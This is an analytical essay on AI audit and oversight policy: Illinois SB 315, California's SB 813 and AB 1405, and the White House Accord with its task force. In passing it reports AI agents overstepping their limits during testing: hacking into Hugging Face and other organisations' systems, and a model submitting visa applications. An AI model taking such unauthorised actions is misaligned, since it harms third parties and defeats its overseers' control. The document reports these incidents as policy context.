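The Attorney General and the emergency management agency receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the company may make the same redactions for them as for the public. This is a serious weakness, because a company could black out the details of a violation as a trade secret, and the Attorney General, who enforces the law, might never see them. The Attorney General could probably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

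### Fines

The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same as in New York. A company can be fined for failing to have an audit, breaking its own framework, making misleading statements, or failing to publish a required document or report an incident. Only the Attorney General can bring a case for these fines, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue. The emergency management agency can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. The act has no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

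An audit makes it more likely that someone will notice a violation. But a company that gains more than $1 million from a violation would still profit after paying the $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught, so the law also relies on the embarrassment of a bad audit report.

### Compliance is not adequacy

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to asking every new model 50 questions about making biological weapons, and to delaying release if the model answers more than 45 correctly. Its latest model gets 40 right, and the developer releases it. The auditor confirms from the records that the developer asked all 50 questions and that the responsible executive reviewed the score, and finds the developer compliant. A biologist might be alarmed by 40 correct answers, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 45 was a sensible limit.

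A more cautious competitor would probably get a worse audit report if it set its limit at 10 and released a model scoring 12, even though its model contains far less knowledge about biological weapons.

An audit of adequacy would examine whether the questions, the limit and the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. That would require a standard the company hadn't written, which the act doesn't provide. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". The law firm Akerman calls the law "intentionally modest".

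The auditor can go somewhat further by objecting if a framework leaves out a required topic, or if the executive in charge of safety has no real power to stop a release. The ban on misleading statements may also help. If the first developer had told the public that its limit of 45 ruled out any serious danger, while its own scientists were warning that it didn't, the auditor would have to consider whether that statement was misleading.

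A compliance audit can also settle disputes that outsiders can't. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, OpenAI replied that the disputed safeguards didn't apply to that model. An auditor in Illinois would have to check such a claim against the company's internal records. Although the company would have picked the auditor, an audit is still better than letting the company interpret its own promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a broader move from disclosure to verification.

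### How the bill changed

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, took over SB 315, a dormant bill, and on May 11 filed an *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) that replaced its whole text. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The first draft had almost no rules on who could be an auditor. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained in committee that nothing in it would prevent "my next-door neighbor" from doing the job (Schweikert's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026)). On May 19, Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which made all the changes in the table. Curran later became a co-sponsor.

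| | Draft of May 11 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Audits start | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | Demonstrated competence |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule | No financial interest on either side, and a fee that doesn't depend on the results |
| Limits on the auditor's access | None stated | Company may restrict notes and copying |
| Failures the auditor must report | Any it identifies | Material deviations |
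| What the company may hide from the state | Only what federal law requires | The same as from the public |

The new rules on competence and conflicts of interest improved the bill, but the last two changes weakened it. Schweikert reports that the amendments reflected requests from the emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Schweikert doesn't say who wanted which change.

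### Supporters and opponents

According to Moore's *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill and hired lobbyists in the state capital. OpenAI said that it would prefer national standards but that similar laws in several states were creating "a de facto nationwide approach". It has called this strategy "reverse federalism" (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

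OpenAI had earlier backed another Illinois bill, which would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, later said that the company's blanket support for that bill was an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

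Both companies had good commercial reasons to accept SB 315. California already required them to publish frameworks, and an audit against a document they write themselves is much less threatening than a rule that could block a release. But Anthropic also supported a broader bill by Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315. His *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* included outside audits and child-protection plans for chatbots. Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version of that act before switching to SB 315, which she said reflected "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations.

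Most of the organised opposition came from trade associations, including NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple and Amazon as partners. They objected mainly to the audits.

### Are there enough auditors?

CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) argues that there is no credible system for auditing AI companies and no recognised certification, licensing or oversight of auditors. CCIA wanted Illinois to study the question first, as it says Virginia and Connecticut are doing. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) warned that companies could break the law simply because they couldn't find a qualified auditor.

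Didech replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits (Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026)). Scott Wisor of Secure AI expected developers to use Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, or possibly research organisations such as METR and Transluce. Legislators also gave the audit market an extra year to develop.

Didech's answer is fairly convincing for compliance audits. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company carried out a procedure and whether the right person signed off on it. They would find it much harder to judge whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was well designed, but the act mostly doesn't require this. A fixed date, unlike a study, also gives firms a reason to hire experts.

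The lack of standards is a bigger problem. The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, but nobody has agreed on equivalent standards for frontier AI safety. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testified for NetChoice that the bill offered no way to develop them. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same company had "substantially complied". New York City's experience suggests that auditors will appear once a law requires them, but that their work may be poor if nobody reviews it, and SB 315 doesn't assign anyone to review it. The act also has no exception for a company that searches for a qualified auditor and finds none, whereas the EU's Code of Practice has a similar exception for outside testing.

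NetChoice's Bos also objected to two provisions that the act does not contain: a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and vague rules on children's emotional distress.

### Cost and secrecy

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The revenue threshold addresses most of this objection. Start-ups below it need no audit, and a $5 million audit would cost a company just above it 1 percent of its revenue.

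Kudon replied that $500 million will seem smaller as the industry grows, and that companies adapting someone else's open model could count as frontier developers. The second point has some force, because the final act omits a clause in the May 19 amendment that specified when a company modifying another developer's model would count. But a small company that met the definition would face only the lighter duties, such as reporting incidents.

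Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, told WIRED that the bill would make companies "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors". The bill already let companies restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks, but they make it harder for an auditor to document its findings or defend its conclusions. The audit report must describe the method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, so readers may be able to tell if the company was too restrictive, unless the company redacts that part.

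### One more state with its own rules

NetChoice (2026) told Pritzker that SB 315 went "materially further" than the California and New York laws, although the bill's supporters had presented it as aligned with them. Kudon had hoped that all three states would follow the same framework in the first year. Both were right that Illinois had departed from the other two states, but the audit adds a duty without contradicting their laws, so a developer can use almost the same framework in all three states.

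The sponsors mainly replied that Congress had failed to act. Didech preferred a federal approach but said that states "had no choice but to step in", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He also told WIRED that state laws make federal legislation more likely. Lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40 percent of the US AI market but only 20 percent of the population (Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*). Developers are therefore unlikely to avoid the audits by staying out of Illinois.

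The act also lets a developer declare that it will follow a federal law or guidance document instead, even if Congress doesn't override state law. Illinois must first recognise that the federal requirements for incident reports and independent audits are equivalent or stricter. Breaking the federal requirements would then also violate the Illinois act, and the state's Attorney General could still seek a fine.

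## State-recognised private auditors in California

Under two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, California will vet and register AI auditors, but developers don't have to hire them. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess the risks of AI models. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors who check whether companies have the internal controls they need to comply with state law. Illinois, by contrast, requires large developers to hire an auditor but has no procedure for vetting auditors.

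State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 went much further in 2025, when it would have protected AI companies from most injury lawsuits if a private body had certified their system.

### Regulatory markets

The bill resembles a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They would divide the work differently:

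1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of injuries from self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can achieve that outcome.
3. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government monitors the results and can withdraw a private regulator's licence.

Competition should reward better methods. Suppose one private regulator charges $10 million a year to check driving software by hand, and a rival builds a simulator that finds the same faults for $4 million. Car companies would switch to the rival unless the first regulator improved. A government agency with no competitors is under less pressure to innovate.

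But another regulator could charge $4 million because it skips half the tests. Car companies might like that one even better, since it would approve their software with less trouble. The government would have to notice that this regulator's clients were causing more injuries. It could probably do so for car crashes, which are common, but not for rare disasters. Suppose a good regulator keeps each client's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at one in 1,000, while a careless one lets it rise to one in 200. If each has ten clients, the careless regulator still has a 61 percent chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe, compared with 90 percent for the good one. The government could therefore learn little from a clean record. It would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the expertise that Hadfield and Clark think it lacks.

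### The 2025 bill: immunity for certified systems

In March 2025 McNerney replaced the unrelated text of SB 813 with a proposal for private certifiers, which the bill called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Each certifier would have written its own plan for certifying AI models and applications, including the standards. The Attorney General would have reviewed the plans and designated at least one certifier for a three-year term, but could not have changed the plans.

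This was a regulatory market, except that the government would not have set a measurable outcome and companies would not have had to buy certification. To encourage certification, the bill would have made the certificate a complete defence if a certified system injured someone or damaged property, unless the misconduct was intentional. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, called this "near total immunity".

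Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations could qualify as certifiers, and that it was one of them. Fathom therefore stood to gain from the bill. It argued that private experts could update their standards as quickly as the technology changed, and that developers would compete for their approval, creating "a race to the top".

The committee's analysts predicted that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. They also pointed out that each certifier would have audited its own independence from the AI industry, and that the worst penalty it would have faced was losing its designation.

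Which prediction is right depends on why a developer wants the certificate. A hospital might pay more for diagnostic software approved by a strict certifier, if it could tell which certifiers were strict. But the bill gave every certificate the same legal effect, so a developer worried mainly about lawsuits would have had a strong incentive to pick the most lenient certifier.

Consumer groups objected strongly to the immunity. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. Its developer could have escaped liability even if the Attorney General had already started to revoke the certifier's designation. The groups also opposed giving so much public authority to private bodies.

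Before the committee's hearing on April 29, 2025, McNerney had agreed to replace the defence with a weaker protection, a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. An injured person could overcome it with contrary evidence. The Attorney General would also have set minimum requirements for certifiers' plans and rules on conflicts of interest.

### The commission that legislators dropped

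A later version removed the presumption, renamed the certifiers IVOs and created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission to oversee them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of the bill. At first, commission members could not work for AI companies or directly own shares in them. By June 2026, the bill reserved two of the commission's seven seats for businesses that develop or deploy AI.

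The governor would originally have appointed five of the commission's seven members. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, asked legislators to share the appointments, and they amended the bill to give one each to the Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The governor would still have chosen four members, because the same amendments let him appoint the commission's accountant.

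The commission was to write a minimum standard, based on what state law requires, and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced standard. This design was closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea, because a public body would have defined good performance and private experts would have measured it. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare, transport and cybersecurity.

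The commission would also have been expensive. The Assembly's fiscal analysts expected the bill to cost tens of millions of dollars. On August 24, six days before the final votes, legislators removed the commission and both standards, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, a state department.

| | March 2025 | After the April 2025 hearing | July 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
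| Who recognises the private bodies | Attorney General | Attorney General | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using the commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
| Who sets the safety standard | Each private body | Each private body, within minimum rules | The commission | Nobody in particular |
| Effect in an injury lawsuit | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care | An audit is relevant evidence | An audit is relevant evidence |

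### What remains of SB 813

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no commission, immunity or presumption. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish its criteria for recognising IVOs and its procedures for suspending or removing them. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no deadline for recognising the first IVO.

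Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so California will decide which auditors are competent but not how safe an AI model has to be. Two IVOs could apply different limits to the same model, and the developer could hire whichever it preferred. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, which may help outsiders spot a lenient one. But IVOs don't have to report their findings about any model. Earlier versions of the legislation required them to report at least the combined results of their assessments.

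The funding rules also changed late. The August 24 version defined an IVO as having no financial dependence on the company it assesses. Two days later, legislators deleted this and let the company pay "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The state had not offered to pay for assessments, so someone else had to, but this arrangement leaves IVOs with an incentive to please the companies that pay them.

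The law still forbids an IVO from depending on the company operationally, but this rule may be hard to apply. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to the California Senate's *In The News*. It did the work with a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. The agency will have to decide whether an evaluator that needs this much help from a developer can count as independent.

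### The register of auditors

AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, deals with more conventional audits. From January 1, 2029, anyone must register with the Government Operations Agency before offering, selling or conducting an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If a developer hired a firm to check whether it was following its SB 53 safety framework, the firm would probably need to register. A laboratory that only tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon might not need to. Anthropic, which supported SB 813, similarly said that auditors assess a company's internal controls, while IVOs can assess the model itself.

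Registered auditors must disclose which California laws they audit under, which standards they use and why they believe their methods are accurate. An audit report must include the results, any fixes the auditor thinks appropriate, and any important gaps in the evidence or access it had. Illinois doesn't require auditors to report such gaps. But the California report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

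The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the client.
- The people conducting an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on it.
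- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The 2025 version of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law has no such waiting period.

Accounting firms satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that a firm has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which conducts its own investigation.

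According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law sets no fines, but the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and can refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority. Removal could ruin a small firm that only does AI audits, but the agency can investigate only after it receives a report of misconduct. New York City's experience suggests that such reports may be rare. Clients have no reason to report a lenient auditor, so the best source of reports is probably the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report violations.

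The agency estimated that running the 2025 version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 registered auditors had to split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would keep out many small firms and university teams.

### A fatal accident with certified software

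An example adapted from one by the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts illustrates the dispute over immunity. A developer sells certified driving software to a taxi company. The company notices that the software often misses pedestrians in heavy rain but keeps its cars on the road, and one kills a pedestrian.

Under the March 2025 version, the victim's family could not have won damages for negligence from either company, though the certifier might have lost its designation.

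The April amendments would not have protected the taxi company, because the presumption covered only developers. It would have favoured the developer, but the family could have overcome it with internal test results showing that the developer knew about the problem. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so this protection was far weaker than the original.

Under the signed law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can ask what the auditor did. If the auditor tested the software in heavy rain and the developer fixed the faults it found, the audit is good evidence of care. It is weak evidence if the auditor only read documents, or if the developer has rewritten the software since. If the auditor warned about the rain and the developer ignored the warning, the audit could help the family's case.

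A court would probably have done something similar without SB 813. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had complied with meaningful standards, and that injured people should not lose their rights because a certifier's standards were inadequate.

Defenders of a safe harbour can reply that such evidence is a poor reward, because a careful developer that pays for a demanding assessment may still face years of litigation and an unpredictable jury. According to the 2025 bill's preamble, reducing this risk would encourage both investment and greater care. A voluntary scheme has to offer companies an incentive to buy the service, whereas in a true regulatory market the government could require them to buy it.

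Full immunity is too generous, however, because it removes the incentive to deal with dangers that the certifier missed. Suppose the developer discovers the rain problem after certification. Fixing it would cost $2 million, and leaving it would cause an expected $10 million in injuries. Under ordinary liability, the fix is clearly worth the money. With immunity, the developer saves $2 million by leaving the software alone, unless the certifier finds out or customers leave. The analysts added that companies using certified systems would have a reason not to look for dangers, since they could lose their protection only by causing harm intentionally.

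A narrower safe harbour would do less damage. Dean Ball, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, proposed one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that chose to be certified would gain protection from liability when customers misused their models. The developer of the driving software would not qualify for this protection, because nobody misused the software.

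### Will anyone hire them?

Neither law requires developers to undergo audits. SB 813 expressly rules out such a requirement, and AB 1405 regulates only the auditors. California legislators had tried to require audits in several earlier bills, including SB 53, but removed the requirement before passing them. Business groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, partly by arguing that AI auditing lacks proper standards, an objection also raised against the Illinois law. The two California laws start to address that objection, but firms may be reluctant to invest in becoming auditors before anyone has to hire them.

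With the immunity gone, the consumer groups that had fought the 2025 bill were no longer on the Assembly committee's list of opponents in July 2026. The remaining opposition came mostly from business. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to rely on established international standards bodies. The Chamber of Commerce feared that separate state rules would be hardest on small companies operating across the country. CalMatters also lists the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of new technology, as an opponent, so free-market support for private certification did not extend to every version of the idea.

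The Business Software Alliance, the only opponent on the Senate's final list, thought the law was premature and did too little to ensure that IVOs are competent. It also warned that voluntary audits could become expected, because the law gives "identified standards" weight in court without defining them. SB 813 prevents a court from holding a company liable solely for failing to meet a standard, but a jury might still wonder why a company had skipped an audit that all its competitors had undergone. This pressure to undergo audits would be useful if the audits are good.

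Developers have been friendlier to the California laws. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called the laws a step in the right direction, according to CIO Dive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects them to lead to "more required or expected audits". Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

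Demand may come from outside California first. The Illinois audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, the same day as California's deadline for publishing its IVO criteria. An auditor that later gained California's recognition could use it to show the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires. Other states may also recognise verifiers. Virginia's governor approved a bill on IVOs in April (FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026)), although McNerney's office and Fathom describe SB 813 as the first state framework of its kind (ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). If each state sets its own criteria, a verifier might need recognition in several, unless Congress creates a federal licence, as the FRONTIER Act would.

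## The White House Accord and its outside auditors

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures from AI developers. In June 2026 President Donald Trump invited them to let federal agencies review their models before release. In September six companies signed his Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits. Neither arrangement carries a legal penalty, so both help show what a law would add to the steps companies will agree to without one.

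### The June order and federal review

Trump's executive order of early June created a 30-day window in which agencies can examine a frontier model. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Developers don't have to take part, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

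A voluntary review can become an approval requirement in practice if companies are afraid to release a model that officials dislike. In China, officials similarly turned a filing requirement into an approval requirement. But China's regulator can take an unregistered service offline, and the June order gives US officials no comparable power.

The government has other kinds of leverage. It is a large customer for AI, and it can create problems for a company in ways that have little to do with AI safety. In early 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The dispute wasn't about releasing a model, but other developers could see how a conflict with the administration might harm them.

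The best evidence that federal review works as a form of approval would be a model that a company held back because reviewers objected. Evidence that testing changes models is easier to find. Brundage and colleagues reported that developers have fixed safety problems that CAISI and its British counterpart found. But a company may fix a fault because it agrees that the fault is serious, not because it thinks it needs permission, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Since the order leaves the final decision with the developer, a company that postpones a launch after a review can always present the delay as its own choice.

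The review is therefore closer to testing backed by some political pressure than to licensing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval a legal requirement.

### What the six companies promised

Trump announced the Accord on September 29, after a White House lunch with technology executives. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

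The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) and some other accounts list xAI instead of SpaceX, which bought xAI in February. "Super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI. On the same day, Trump signed a separate order replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in government use (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

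The Accord has four points. Companies promise to have controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to give the staff who oversee it enough authority. They also agree to work with independent auditors and to have an independent board committee review internal reports on the controls. One stated aim is that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

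Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Axios summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

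Meta signed the Accord after refusing to sign the EU's stricter Code of Practice, which shows how little the Accord requires. Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code but not the Accord.

### The task force and its deadlines

A task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force oversees the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

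The task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Unlike a regulator, it had no law or fine to back up that warning.

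The Accord itself had no dates. On December 3 the task force met the six companies, and the White House published these commitments, listed in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- by December 31, 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls
- by January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

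Because of the word "aim", a company whose committee hasn't met by the end of January may not have broken even its voluntary promise. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. These standards are due about two weeks before the task force's 120 days run out, so its conclusions may come too late to shape the first version.

### Who audits, and for whom

The table compares the terms that the White House has announced with the audit duty in Illinois, which starts in 2028.

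| | The Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company |
| Who must approve the choice | Nobody named | Nobody |
| Rules about the auditor | External and independent | Demonstrated competence, no financial interest, and a fee that doesn't depend on the results |
| What the auditor may see | No stated right of access | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit |
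| Who receives the findings | Not specified | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| Deadline for finishing | None | None |
| Maximum fine for having no audit | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an external auditor by signing a contract with a firm that knows little about AI, letting it see only documents, and keeping its report private. That company would meet the deadline just as well as a conscientious one that hired a strong team and gave it access to models, training records and staff.

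Audits under the Accord may be broader than those in Illinois, where the auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework. The Accord's auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which should mean examining the systems themselves. OpenAI's agents would have failed such an audit when they broke into Hugging Face.

A system can work as intended and still be dangerous. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer every biology question accurately, and it then gives a user correct instructions for making a pathogen more infectious. An auditor who only compared the model's behavior with the developer's intentions would have no reason to object, even though preventing this kind of misuse is a main purpose of many frontier safety frameworks.

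### Missing a date

Because there is no fine, *F* in the earlier deterrence formula is zero. A company benefits from keeping a promise only if *p* × *L* > *g*, where *L* now includes any loss of goodwill in Washington as well as damage to the company's reputation.

If a company could save $50 million by not hiring an auditor, journalists would probably notice. With a 90 percent chance of discovery, the prospect of losing about $56 million if caught would be enough to deter it. If the company could save the same amount by hiring an undemanding auditor, and outsiders had only a 10 percent chance of finding out, the loss would have to exceed $500 million. The Accord is therefore likely to be better at getting companies to hire auditors than at getting them to hire good ones.

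Another possible sanction is a lawsuit for deception. The FTC can sue companies that break public promises to consumers, and its chairman helps lead the task force. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the FTC. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so the agency is unlikely to sue a company that the White House wants to protect. State attorneys general are less constrained. California's suit against OpenAI already relies on the company's public statements about safety, and a broken promise under the Accord could support a similar claim if a court found the promise specific enough to mislead anyone.

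### Oversight bodies inside the companies

Some of the signatories already had internal bodies with more formal power than anything in the Accord. Anthropic, for example, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who cannot have a financial stake in the company, and the trustees choose their successors. The trust elects some of the company's directors and was designed to eventually elect a majority.

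The trust can't directly stop the release of a model. It could elect directors who would block the release or replace the chief executive, but that might take months, while a launch decision may take days. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power, because it can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the foundation's board appoints its members. Its independence from the company is limited, because every foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer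 scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, citing the confidentiality of its work.

The power to block releases also can't prevent harm that occurs during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The Accord's internal teams look weaker than either body. Each company forms its own team, and the commitments announced in December don't give these teams power to halt a test or a release. The Accord promises oversight staff enough authority, but companies decide how much is enough. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack, while executives pressed for faster testing (Duball). A safety team that could only warn its managers could have been ignored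 too.

The board committees could do more, since directors can overrule management. OpenAI could use its existing committee for the Accord's review. Anthropic would need to assign the review to some of its directors, because its trustees are not a board committee. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and could replace directors who blocked a release he wanted. An independent director there has less protection than a state regulator, whom the company can't dismiss.

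### The case for voluntary commitments

The Accord's greatest strength is speed. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing and a year before Illinois can require an audit. Firms that audit developers under the Accord could also gain experience they would need for the Illinois audits.

Voluntary review may also give the government better access, because a company has less reason to hide a weakness from testers who can't use it to block or delay a product. National security agencies know things about foreign hackers that private auditors don't. But under voluntary review, a company could show officials only what suits it, which a law with inspection powers could prevent.

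The Accord's flexibility is easier to demonstrate, since the task force added dates to it in a single meeting, while changing a statute can take years. Zuckerberg defended the agreement as "a start" and said it wouldn't be the only thing the companies ever did. Voluntary practices can also become legal duties, as safety frameworks did in California.

Trump argued for self-policing by saying that models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". This is a weak reason to avoid regulation, because government institutes already test models before release and the Accord itself relies on outside auditors.

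### The case against

The main objection is that the Accord matters least when safety is expensive. A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and the Accord doesn't stop companies outside it from taking advantage. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the White House that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", but if that were always true, companies would need neither an accord nor a law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the risks.

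The promises are hard to judge unless companies publish their auditors' names, terms and findings. Otherwise, the public will learn that audits exist but not what the auditors found. Even New York City's weak hiring law requires employers to post audit results.

The Accord also depends heavily on one administration, which can change the deadlines, excuse a company or lose interest. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that the task force would prevent "overregulation". The task force is also close to the companies. After the December meeting, the White House said that officials and the companies had together "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The assessment may well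 be correct, but it would be more reassuring from a body that didn't issue it alongside the companies that made the discoveries.

A political donation adds to the doubts about the Accord. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The administration wrote no penalties into the Accord and can decide privately how hard to press each signatory, though the donation doesn't prove that the terms were a favour.

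Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. A board could outlast the task force and might give the Accord a more stable overseer, but its value would depend on whether members had secure terms and the power to inspect, neither of which he has proposed. He also still opposes federal legislation, which a board would probably need to have lasting powers over companies that refuse to cooperate.

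## The FRONTIER Act: federally licensed verifiers

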